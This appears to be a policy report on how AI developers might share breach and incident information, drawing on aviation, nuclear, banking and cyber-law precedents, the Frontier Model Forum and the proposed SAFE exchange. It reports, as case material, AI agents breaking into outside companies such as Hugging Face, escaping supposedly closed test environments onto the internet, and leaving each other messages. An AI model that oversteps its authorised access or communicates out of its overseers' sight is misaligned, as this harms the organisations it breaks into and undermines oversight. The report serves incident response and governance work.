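If 50 owners had equal maximums and an accident at one plant caused $1 billion in excess losses, each owner would owe $20 million. Jack Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the official regulator, argues that this arrangement is what made INPO effective. Membership is voluntary in theory, but he says it would be almost impossible to insure a plant outside INPO.

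### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, gives the fullest explanation of why competing companies accepted these arrangements. After Three Mile Island, plant owners believed that the public would not distinguish a careful company from a careless one, and that another serious accident anywhere might close every plant in the country. A well-run company could therefore lose its whole investment because of another company's mistake. It could help protect itself by inspecting other companies' plants and letting them inspect its own. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives the same motive.

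Besides shared danger, Rees stressed the importance of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can order a plant to shut. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with too little effect. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's leaders were at fault, and the top executives soon left.

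The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, credits both INPO and a strong independent regulator with the improvement at American plants in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). In 2010 a White House commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a body like INPO for oil drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

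### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines, dams and cybersecurity, to see what a reporting system for AI could borrow. They found that few systems manage both to learn from incidents and to hold somebody responsible for them. The two aims require opposite rules, since people will not volunteer mistakes to an office that fines them. Aviation and nuclear power each assign the aims to separate organizations. NASA and INPO handle learning, while the FAA and the NRC handle accountability.

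A second finding is that a system should take reports from as many kinds of people as possible. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different aviation jobs. In the wildlife study, at least ten smaller systems supplemented the main one. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added details to another 7 percent that someone else had already sent. The finding also applies to a shared breach, where each company may hold different evidence. In the Okta case, 1Password had the first sign of trouble, BeyondTrust had the network address and Okta had the logs.

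Wei and Heim also judge that an incident database needs the support of both industry and government. The existing public databases of AI incidents have little support from either, and often lack the details needed to prevent a repeat. The study leaves out attacks in which an outsider breaks into an AI system, so its advice was not written for a case like Okta's. The advice fits the 2026 test breaches better, because AI agents caused the harm themselves.

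### How far the comparison with AI holds

A pilot who reports to NASA mainly fears a fine or a suspended licence, and the FAA can waive both. A developer that reports a breach must also consider customers, shareholders and regulators in several countries, and no single agency can make promises for all of them. A reporting system for AI developers could accept reports from employees instead, as ASRS does. The OpenAI staff who noticed agents leaving each other messages in May 2026 could then have reported it without waiting for their leaders to see why it mattered. But NASA's reporters are hard to identify partly because there are so many pilots. Anyone reading a report about a frontier developer's research servers could narrow the author down to a few teams.

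The FAA's waiver is valuable to pilots only because the agency can punish those who do not have one. No agency licenses AI engineers, and a firm that expects no penalty for staying silent gains nothing from a promise of leniency.

The rule on crimes is a more awkward problem for a proposed AI exchange modelled on the aviation system, because breaking into a computer system is a crime in most countries. If an AI body copied NASA's exclusions exactly, it would have to send most breach reports to the authorities with the victim's name attached. Only near misses and vulnerabilities would stay confidential, and firms already find those easier to admit.

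An intermediary would also have to decide which names to remove. Until 1995 the aviation database left out the make and model of the aircraft, which must have made some reports much less useful to airlines that flew the same type. In a shared breach, the equivalent detail is the supplier's name. BeyondTrust's report would have helped nobody if an intermediary had deleted Okta's name, yet Okta had the most to lose from the report.

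Breach reports also need to be handled faster than aviation safety reports. NASA allows its analysts five working days to read a report, which is reasonable for a hazard such as a badly marked taxiway. In the Drift case, the intruder took about five days to explore Cloudflare's records and copy its support cases.

Aviation can publish reports of near misses without making the hazards more dangerous. People have searched NASA's public database of these reports more than 420,000 times since 2006, and aviation is probably safer for it. Intruders would search a similar database of AI incidents for flaws that nobody had fixed yet. INPO shares lessons only among its members, which suits AI better in this respect but would leave out non-member companies, and Hugging Face might well have been one of those.

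Rees's argument depends on one company's failure harming its rivals too. It helped that most nuclear companies sold electricity in separate territories, so one company's disgrace did not bring another any customers. AI developers compete directly, and a breach at one may increase the others' sales unless it is bad enough to turn the public or lawmakers against them all.

Insurance could give AI developers some of the common interest they lack. In the earlier example with no penalty for concealment, Alder saved 1.4 million dollars by staying silent while ten other firms lost 40 million. If all eleven had agreed to share those losses equally, silence would have cost Alder a further 3.6 million, and it would have done better to report. Alder would have owed its share of the others' losses even if nobody discovered its breach. But a firm whose rivals pay most of its losses has less reason to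 protect itself. Nuclear insurers can limit that risk by charging more for a plant with a poor INPO grade. Insurers could do the same for AI developers only if the developers first let somebody inspect and grade them.

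## Information sharing centres: banking and the planned centre for AI

Banks compete for the same customers, as AI developers do, unlike most nuclear companies. Thousands of financial firms still warn each other about attacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). The US government has been planning a similar centre for AI since July 2025.

### Who belongs to FS-ISAC

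In 1998 a presidential directive called on each critical sector of the American economy to set up an organisation to share information about cyber threats. The financial industry founded FS-ISAC, a non-profit, the following year. In slides from 2015, Charles Bretz of FS-ISAC counted 68 members in 2004 and 5,900 participants in 2014. A leaflet for small lenders, FS-ISAC's *Credit Union Council*, gave a total of nearly 7,000 firms in 2016. It also cited a 2014 recommendation by a council of federal bank regulators that institutions of all sizes take part. Some firms may have joined mainly to satisfy their examiners, an incentive AI developers lack because they have no examiners.

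According to FS-ISAC's *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023), annual dues depend on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, judged by measures such as assets and revenue. The higher of the nine fee tiers include more user accounts and an automatic feed of threat indicators. In 2016 a small credit union could join for $21 a month. Retailers and hotels have their own centre, and RH-ISAC's *Become a Member* lists fees from $550 for the smallest companies to $44,000 for those with revenue above $20 billion. A frontier developer could easily afford either centre's fees, so cost probably isn't what stops AI companies from building something similar.

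FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, in force since 2022, bar regulators from its sharing channels, except for staff who need the warnings to protect their own agency's systems. FS-ISAC passes a member's information to governments only with that member's permission, and does not name the member. A bank can therefore tell its competitors about an attack without telling the officials who might fine it, though the law may require it to report to them separately.

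### The path of one warning

If Alder, Birch and Cedar were banks that belonged to FS-ISAC, Alder's engineer could report the intruder's network address the same night. In one route shown in Bretz's slides, the engineer posts to an email list, and other members reply with a first analysis and some advice. FS-ISAC's staff then finish the analysis, remove Alder's name and send an alert to all members.

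She can also use Share, FS-ISAC's alert system. Software confirms that the report comes from a member, extracts the address and checks it against earlier reports, and analysts assess the submission. Members with the automatic feed receive the address in a format their security software can read, so Birch might block it before anyone there opens the alert. In 2023, 1Password and BeyondTrust each contacted Okta, and neither appears to have known about the other. Okta's customers had nobody to compare their reports.

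The rules set no deadline for an alert. For major incidents, FS-ISAC's *Incident Response* describes a chat channel for all members, sometimes a private one for the firms directly hit, and briefings at short notice. Banks under attack also talk in small, carefully chosen groups. American Banker's *Security Incidents Forge A Band of Brothers* quotes William Nelson, then FS-ISAC's chief executive, warning that nothing would get done on a call with 400 or 500 people.

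Ordinary vendors cannot see Share or the chat channels, so banks can discuss a supplier's suspected breach there privately. But someone still has to tell the supplier, because it has the list of victims. FS-ISAC's programme for critical suppliers, such as Google Cloud, lets them communicate directly with members during an incident. Under the antitrust rules, members can report that a supplier has leaked its customers' keys, but they may not use FS-ISAC to organise a boycott of it.

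### The Traffic Light Protocol

Whoever submits information labels it with a colour that indicates how widely recipients may share it. Security teams in many industries use this convention, called the Traffic Light Protocol. FS-ISAC treats information without a colour as amber.

| Colour | Who may receive the information | What Alder might mark this way |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the recipients that the source specifies | How many records it lost, for other banks that the intruder entered |
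| Amber | Members' staff who need to know, and service providers under a duty of confidentiality | The network address and the supplier's name |
| Green | Also peers, trusted government bodies and other infrastructure organisations, but not the public | The intruder's method, once the supplier has cancelled the keys |
| White | Anyone | General advice on limiting what a supplier's key can open |

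Under amber, Birch can warn its own contractors, but not a company outside FS-ISAC that uses the same tool. The victims of the Okta and Drift breaches came from many industries, so an amber warning within one sector would not have reached many of them.

Members must respect the colours even after they leave, but a court can override them. FS-ISAC asks for advance notice of subpoenas so that it can try to limit what a court obtains. NASA avoids this problem by keeping no record of who sent a report. FS-ISAC evidently keeps some records of who shares, because it considers members' sharing activity when it fills seats on the committees that set its threat levels. The chance of a seat gives members a small reason to contribute, but the same records could help a plaintiff find out which bank had been breached.

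### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

American companies that warn each other also rely on a federal law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It has the same initials as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps companies defend their networks. The Act covers defensive measures and threat indicators. It defines indicators broadly enough to include the attacker's method, but the definition covers only information necessary to describe or identify a threat.

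Sharing under the Act is voluntary. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, lists four kinds of protection for companies that do it:

- Liability: nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the Act allows.
- Antitrust: competitors may exchange indicators and help each other against a threat, though they still may not fix prices or divide up markets.
- Confidentiality: journalists and rivals cannot use a public-records request to obtain indicators that a company has given the federal government.
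- Enforcement: regulators may not use the shared indicators to act against the company's lawful activities.

Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information and remove any it knows of that does not directly concern the threat. Alder could send Birch the intruder's address and a description of the kinds of records taken, but it would have to leave out its customers' names. While the Act is in force, antitrust law is a weak reason for Alder not to call Birch.

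The Act protects Alder from liability for sharing the information, but Alder's customers can still sue it for losing their records in the breach. The word "necessary" also limits what the Act protects, because much of what other firms could learn from a breach is not needed to identify the threat. If Alder's staff had ignored an alert for two weeks, an explanation of why would probably fall outside the definition, and a careful lawyer would cut it from what Alder shares.

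The 2026 test breaches show how much this could leave out. The name of the OpenAI server that Hugging Face found is clearly an indicator. Other developers might learn more from OpenAI's decision to continue the test after the June alert, but that decision would be much harder to describe as an indicator.

Some attacks on AI companies also do not fit the definitions well. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

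### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress passed the Act to run for ten years, until 30 September 2025. It let the protections lapse during that autumn's government shutdown, and has since renewed them for short periods through temporary funding bills. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports a second lapse. The latest of these bills moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

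A longer extension has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked it. Paul wants an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency with the same initials.

The annual defence bill could bypass the committee. The House version would extend the Act to 2035 and, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, add a definition of AI. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, according to Riley, in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*. A motion to begin debating the Senate's own version had failed on 14 July, when it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. Democrats objected to military action in Iran and to the size of the budget, neither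 of which concerns the Act.

On 1 November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep the ten-year extension in the final bill. On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government beyond 11 December. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reported that the package might include the defence bill and that Thune hoped to publish the text that weekend. Representative Joe Courtney predicted on 5 December that the temporary funding would run into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*. If the defence bill is left out of the package, the Act may be extended by only a few months, and if Congress passes nothing in time, the protections will lapse again.

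A lapse would not make it illegal for Alder to call Birch, but Alder's lawyers would have reason to spend a day reviewing the legal risks first. Companies could promise each other confidentiality by contract, but a contract cannot exempt them from antitrust law. Some defensive monitoring would also become riskier because it might break wiretapping rules, as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* points out.

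Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in how companies share. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting, or from doing more. Established members of FS-ISAC can rely on existing habits and contracts, whereas AI developers would be setting up a centre from nothing.

### Falling use of the federal service

The Act also required the government to run Automated Indicator Sharing, a service through which companies and agencies exchange indicators automatically. The Record reported that, according to an inspector general, the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of indicators they shared fell by 93 percent. The inspector general partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

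FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that CISA attributed part of the fall to a single federal partner that had stopped sharing. This is plausible because the number of participants fell by only a little over half, so either the heaviest contributors left or those who stayed shared much less.

The inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security found that participation in the service had grown in 2019 and 2020 but that the quality of the information had improved little (DHS OIG, 2022). In *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the office found that CISA had no final plan for the service if the Act expired.

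The figures cover only the government's own service, and companies may have shared more through private channels. Several inspectors general jointly reviewed sharing under the Act and rated it adequate but found that barriers remained, according to Mondaq's summary.

It is hard to tell how much difference FS-ISAC makes. Criminals demanded money from more than 100 financial firms and flooded their systems with traffic, and FS-ISAC's *More than 100 Financial Services Firms Hit with DDoS Extortion Attacks* (2021) credits sharing information across borders with reducing the harm. That may well be true, but FS-ISAC was describing its own work, and nobody knows how the firms would have fared without the warnings. FS-ISAC's growth shows that firms find membership worth the fee, but this is weaker evidence of its effect than a count of prevented breaches would be.

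### The AI-ISAC

The White House proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it. SC Media's *AI-powered cyber defenses for critical infrastructure advanced by Trump 'action plan'* noted that the plan proposed no increase in spending. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. It is meant to spread information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors".

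According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said on 3 February 2026 that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was still moving through the government and that he knew of no launch date. The government wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to design the centre well enough that the industry would not later feel the need to create "a separate, parallel group". The leading developers already had a similar arrangement, the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement.

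The government does not appear to have launched the AI-ISAC since then. In July 2026, a year after the plan, developers apparently had no such centre to pass on the warning about Irregular's environments.

CISA's role has become less certain. Geller (2026) reported on 2 November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that the White House had left the agency out of public discussions of its new AI task force. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without CISA. Daniel has also noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the past year, which he attributes to a shortage of staff and money.

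At a task force meeting on 12 November, vice-chair Emil Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, CNA reported. Members also discussed how infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. National standards could give developers a reason to report, which a voluntary centre does not, but someone would still be needed to receive reports at night and warn the other firms.

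It is also unclear who would run the AI-ISAC. Andersen spoke of finding the right balance between government and industry leadership. FS-ISAC's members run it themselves and keep regulators out, which makes it easier to admit a breach there. Developers might be more guarded in a centre led by a federal department, even one that does not regulate AI, unless they knew which other agencies would see their reports.

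### Gold Eagle

The government moved faster on vulnerabilities. In June 2026 an executive order directed several agencies to bring AI developers and essential services together to deal with software flaws that AI models discover. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported the launch of the resulting clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, the following month. Gold Eagle confirms that reported flaws are real, removes duplicates and helps decide which ones to fix first. It then informs the affected companies through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

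Gold Eagle does not handle breaches, and the guide on Mondaq tells companies to keep reporting those through existing channels. Gold Eagle could handle a report like the one OpenAI sent to JFrog, but not news of the agents' message board. It also could not have handled a report of the stolen Drift tokens, because the tokens worked as designed and no software patch could have fixed the problem.

Gold Eagle was probably easier to set up than a centre for breaches, because companies report flaws more readily than breaches. The large number of flaws that AI models were finding also made it more urgent.

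### A separate centre or the existing one

The information technology industry already has a centre, the IT-ISAC, which could take reports from AI developers. The argument for treating AI separately starts with how much now depends on a few models. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, want the government to declare AI a separate critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. They argue that one attack on the companies and systems behind AI could spread through several sectors at once. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports that the designation would also bring free federal services, including help with incidents.

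Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, agrees that frontier models will eventually count as critical infrastructure, but told Johnson that the government could include them in an existing sector, such as information technology or telecommunications. Space and cloud companies have also sought their own sectors. Hayden also expects agencies to fight over who leads on AI security, which could further delay a new centre.

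The supplier breaches of 2023 to 2025 are a reason to prefer the existing centre, because members of a centre open only to AI developers would not have heard from 1Password or BeyondTrust about Okta. A breached developer would also be more anonymous in a large membership than among a handful of rivals, since a report that a stolen token opened a company's customer records could come from any of hundreds of firms.

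The test breaches are a better argument for a specialised group. The developers that used Irregular's environments needed to know that a model had reached the real internet from a supposedly closed test, and few ordinary software companies could have used that information. Developers would also more readily share records of an agent's actions with a few people who understood them than with a thousand members who did not.

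American Banker's *A Glimmer of Hope for Cyberthreat Data Sharing* describes how JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and other large banks formed their own group inside FS-ISAC, which already had a couple of dozen such groups. Frontier developers could form a similar group inside the IT-ISAC, discussing their models among themselves and sending warnings about shared suppliers to all the centre's members. They would not need to wait for the government's memo. But a developer that feared embarrassment in front of its closest rivals would still face them in the smaller group.

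## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

The largest American developers already had a private arrangement while the government was still planning its centre. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to exchange information about AI risks, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. According to the announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers.

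The Forum had also tried sharing on a smaller scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of making a model ignore its safety rules) and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other member companies.

### What members can share

The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in the models, such as jailbreaks or weaknesses that let someone tamper with training data. Threats are attempts to manipulate a frontier model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share the likely attackers, their methods and threat indicators. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

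The Forum describes all three as unique to frontier AI, which excludes much of what happens in a shared breach. Alder's intruder read customer records with a stolen key and never touched a model. The earlier cases fit the published categories unevenly:

| Event | Closest category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses a stolen login to copy model weights | Threats | Good |
| Theft from OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Threats | Doubtful, because the intruder took design details but did not reach the systems that held the models |
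| Okta, Drift and Mixpanel breaches | Threats | Poor, because the intruders took business data and keys to ordinary software |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 2026 | Capabilities of concern | Good, as evidence of hacking ability and autonomy |
| Open internet connection in Irregular's tests, 2026 | None | Poor, because the fault was in how a supplier had set up a test |

The contract may define the categories more broadly than these short descriptions do. Members can also contact each other about anything else, but without the legal protections that the Forum's lawyers negotiated.

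### How members handle it

The Frontier Model Forum lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, all related to safety or security. They include detecting unauthorised access, fixing weaknesses in their own systems and testing models. If Alder and Birch were members, Birch could search its logs for a network address that Alder had shared. But the list does not include passing the address to the supplier that lost the keys, or to another victim. The purpose headed "incident response" covers only advance planning.

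The Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice* says that most of the shared material is technical, but that it can include users' prompts, the model's answers and the times of suspected misuse. It can also include contact details for the staff each member has assigned to this work, so an engineer at one member should be able to find the right person at another. Confidentiality obligations cover any personal data, though the Forum will disclose it if a court or the police make a valid legal demand.

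The Forum has not published the contract or said how much its members share. Its public documents also do not specify how quickly members should send a warning or whether recipients learn who sent it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, judged in November 2025 that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear.

In its *Progress Update* of 16 February 2026, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It said it had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. None of these examples is a member's report of its own breach. The update gives no figures and does not describe any particular warning,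 so outsiders cannot tell how often members share information.

The Forum also planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on 4 June that all six members had joined the agreement, and mentioned no outside participants. As of 10 September, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no announcement of an outside participant.

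### Cooperation against model copying

The clearest known use of the channel is against unauthorised distillation, which means copying a rival's model by using its answers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story published by Hindustan Times in April 2026, reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts and identify who was behind them. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment.

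The three companies had a strong common interest in sharing information because a cheap imitation of one company's model can take customers from all of them. US officials have estimated that such imitations cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one of Bloomberg's unnamed sources. After an ordinary breach, by contrast, customers who leave the breached company may go to a competitor.

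The companies also didn't have to admit an embarrassing failure. Copying does mean that some users got past a developer's controls, but the developer can blame the copier, and being copied suggests its model is worth copying. By April all three had already discussed the problem openly. In February Anthropic had publicly accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude, and OpenAI had sent Congress a memo about DeepSeek. Google had written on its blog about a rise in extraction attempts. L, which in Alder's formula is what a company loses by disclosing, was therefore close to zero.

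Even so, Bloomberg's sources said the companies held back some information because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. In February the Forum had written that its legal arrangements ensured antitrust compliance. Both statements can be true if members comply by sharing less than they would like. Sharing information about distillation may also be legally riskier than sharing it after a breach, because the companies are cooperating against cheaper competitors as well as a security threat. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export-control law, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

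The cooperation shows that competitors can share threat information when an outsider is responsible, but it is weak evidence that they would tell each other about a stolen password or an agent that had escaped from a test.

### The summer 2026 incidents

No public statement seems to show whether members used the Forum's channel to warn one another about the break-ins of summer 2026. The Forum's September list of publications includes nothing about them, though the Forum published a brief on AI agents and biology on 31 July, the day after Anthropic disclosed its incidents. Members may have exchanged warnings confidentially.

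All four developers whose models broke into companies during Irregular's tests belong to the Forum. If Anthropic had alerted the other members on 24 July, when it had found its first three incidents, OpenAI could have found out five days before Irregular told it. Anthropic may not have known which members used Irregular, but it could have asked them all to check any tests Irregular had set up for them.

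The channel would have been less help to Hugging Face, which is not a member. A member that could not identify its attacker could have asked the other developers whether they recognised the server name or storage account the agents had used. Hugging Face could have phoned each developer separately, but it would have had to decide whom to trust while one of them was unknowingly the source of the attack.

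### Promises in developers' safety policies

Most frontier developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. These frameworks could include a commitment to warn competitors. When the Future of Life Institute looked for evidence of sharing within the industry, the only evidence it listed for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta was the Forum's agreement. It found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a Forum member, systematically shares incident data or model failures with other companies.

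The institute found only promises to notify governments. Anthropic promised to tell a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection, and Google DeepMind aimed to inform the authorities if a model posed a serious risk that the company had not contained. Both promises concern what a model can do, so they would not necessarily apply to a break-in at either company. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it could reach contacts at government agencies at any hour. The institute recorded no similar arrangement between any two developers.

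*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. A company that adopted the strongest practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A promise to warn competitors "as appropriate" would still let Alder's lawyers decide whether to warn them.

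A firm promise could still matter, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. But the threat of fines also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The scores measure what companies have written down, and some companies may do more in practice.

### The Paris Call

Some developers made a joint promise on 9 November 2026, when they signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration led by France. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office:

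- The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- Four civil-society organisations also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

Only half of the Forum's members are on the Canadian list. Amazon, Google and Meta are missing, as are the United States and China. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan among the first supporters. Japan's prime minister attended the meeting, but the country is not on the list.

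The signatories promised to share more information and develop "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". That wording covers an agent escaping from a test more clearly than the Forum's categories do. OpenAI and Hugging Face, the companies on either side of the July intrusion, both signed.

But the signatories have not yet set up a system. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), citing a statement from the French presidency, reports that they will study whether to create a mechanism for international cooperation. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the statement gave no timetable or penalties. Accounts of the Call do not explain who should receive an alert, how soon a company must send one, or whether it must tell the other companies at risk as well as governments.

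The Call is not legally binding either. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would never work unless regulators followed it up. The French group CeSIA also complained that the Call lacked a means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

The participating governments plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. These channels could still help with incidents like those at OpenAI, whose staff could have used one to report the agents' message board. A government official would then have had to decide which other developers to tell.

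### A small circle or a wider one

Meserole told Congress that building on relationships that already work would be faster than creating new institutions. The Forum's members have a signed contract and people assigned to the work, while the government's AI centre still has no launch date.

A small group is also less likely to leak. Suppose each company that hears about Alder's breach has a 2 percent chance of letting the news out, independently of the others. With five recipients, as in a six-member group, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent, the figure in the earlier example. With 50 recipients, it is about 64 percent. Reporting confidentially would then cost Alder about as much as staying silent, even with a $30 million penalty for concealment.

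The main disadvantage of keeping the group small is that it leaves out some suppliers and some companies that a breach could harm. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are in the Forum and supply cloud computing to other developers, so the group could respond well to a breach of one of those clouds. But Okta, Salesloft, Mixpanel and Irregular are not members, although each had the best list of the companies at risk in its own case. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere may use the same suppliers as the Forum's members but cannot count on hearing a warning, and neither can the companies that an escaped agent breaks into.

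Members can publish some information outside the group, as Google did with the network addresses from the Drift thefts. Publishing is harder when an indicator could identify the victim or when the intruder still has working keys.

The Forum's plan to expand first to other frontier developers makes sense for jailbreaks, which often work on several companies' models. For a breach that affects several companies, a link to a supplier such as Okta or Irregular would be more useful than a seventh developer. Suppliers would not need access to members' jailbreak collections. The Forum could ask each important supplier for a security contact who would answer at night, and get its members' permission to pass that person a warning without naming the company it came from.

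## The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, a group of technology companies proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The group is much larger than the Frontier Model Forum. Testing firms, software suppliers and companies such as Hugging Face are outside the Forum but could all join SAFE.

That group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, was about a week old. The chip company Nvidia had launched it on 27 July, six days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its members develop and share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. The alliance already had more than 120 members, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

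The draft came out as a request for comments, so anyone could criticise it or propose changes. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies usually investigate AI incidents internally, so what they learn stays with them. SAFE would collect confidential reports, notify the organisations affected, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

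### What members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of incident that members would agree to report:

- An AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Krell adds that the usual process for handling software flaws doesn't suit agents, since there is no patch to issue when a model uses access it should not have had. The agents' message board at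 OpenAI is an example of this problem.

"Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," according to the draft. A belief that an environment was simulated may explain an incident, but the member still has to report it. The break-ins during Irregular's tests would all be reportable, even though Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation. Google's argument that Gemini had done no damage would not have excused the company from filing a confidential report either, because unauthorised access is enough to require one.

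All three kinds of incident involve something an AI system did. Nobody has blamed an AI agent for the thefts at Okta, Salesloft and Mixpanel, so SAFE would probably not have required reports of them. The same goes for the intruder who used Alder's stolen key. A victim may not know at first whether a person or an agent broke in, so a rule that depends on the answer could delay a report while the victim finds out.

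### An incident discovered on a Monday

Suppose Alder tests its agent's hacking skills in an environment rented from a testing firm. At 10 a.m. on Monday 5 October, an engineer finds that the agent reached the internet over the weekend. It logged in to the live database of Dogwood, an invented payroll company, and copied customer records. Birch rents a similar environment from the same firm.

Cybersecurity Dive and Axios both describe the draft's deadlines. If they all run from the moment of discovery, Alder's timetable looks like this:

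| Step | Deadline | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisation | As soon as possible | Monday 5 October |
| Notify customers with a credible data exposure | 72 hours | Thursday 8 October, 10 a.m. |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | Friday 9 October |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | 30 days | Wednesday 4 November |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | Sunday 3 January 2027 |

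Alder would call Dogwood before knowing what had gone wrong, and Dogwood could change its passwords and save its logs that day. Notifying Dogwood's customers would be harder. Only Dogwood knows how to reach them, so the 72-hour deadline is realistic only if someone there takes the first call seriously. Anthropic reached only two of the three companies it tried to contact in July.

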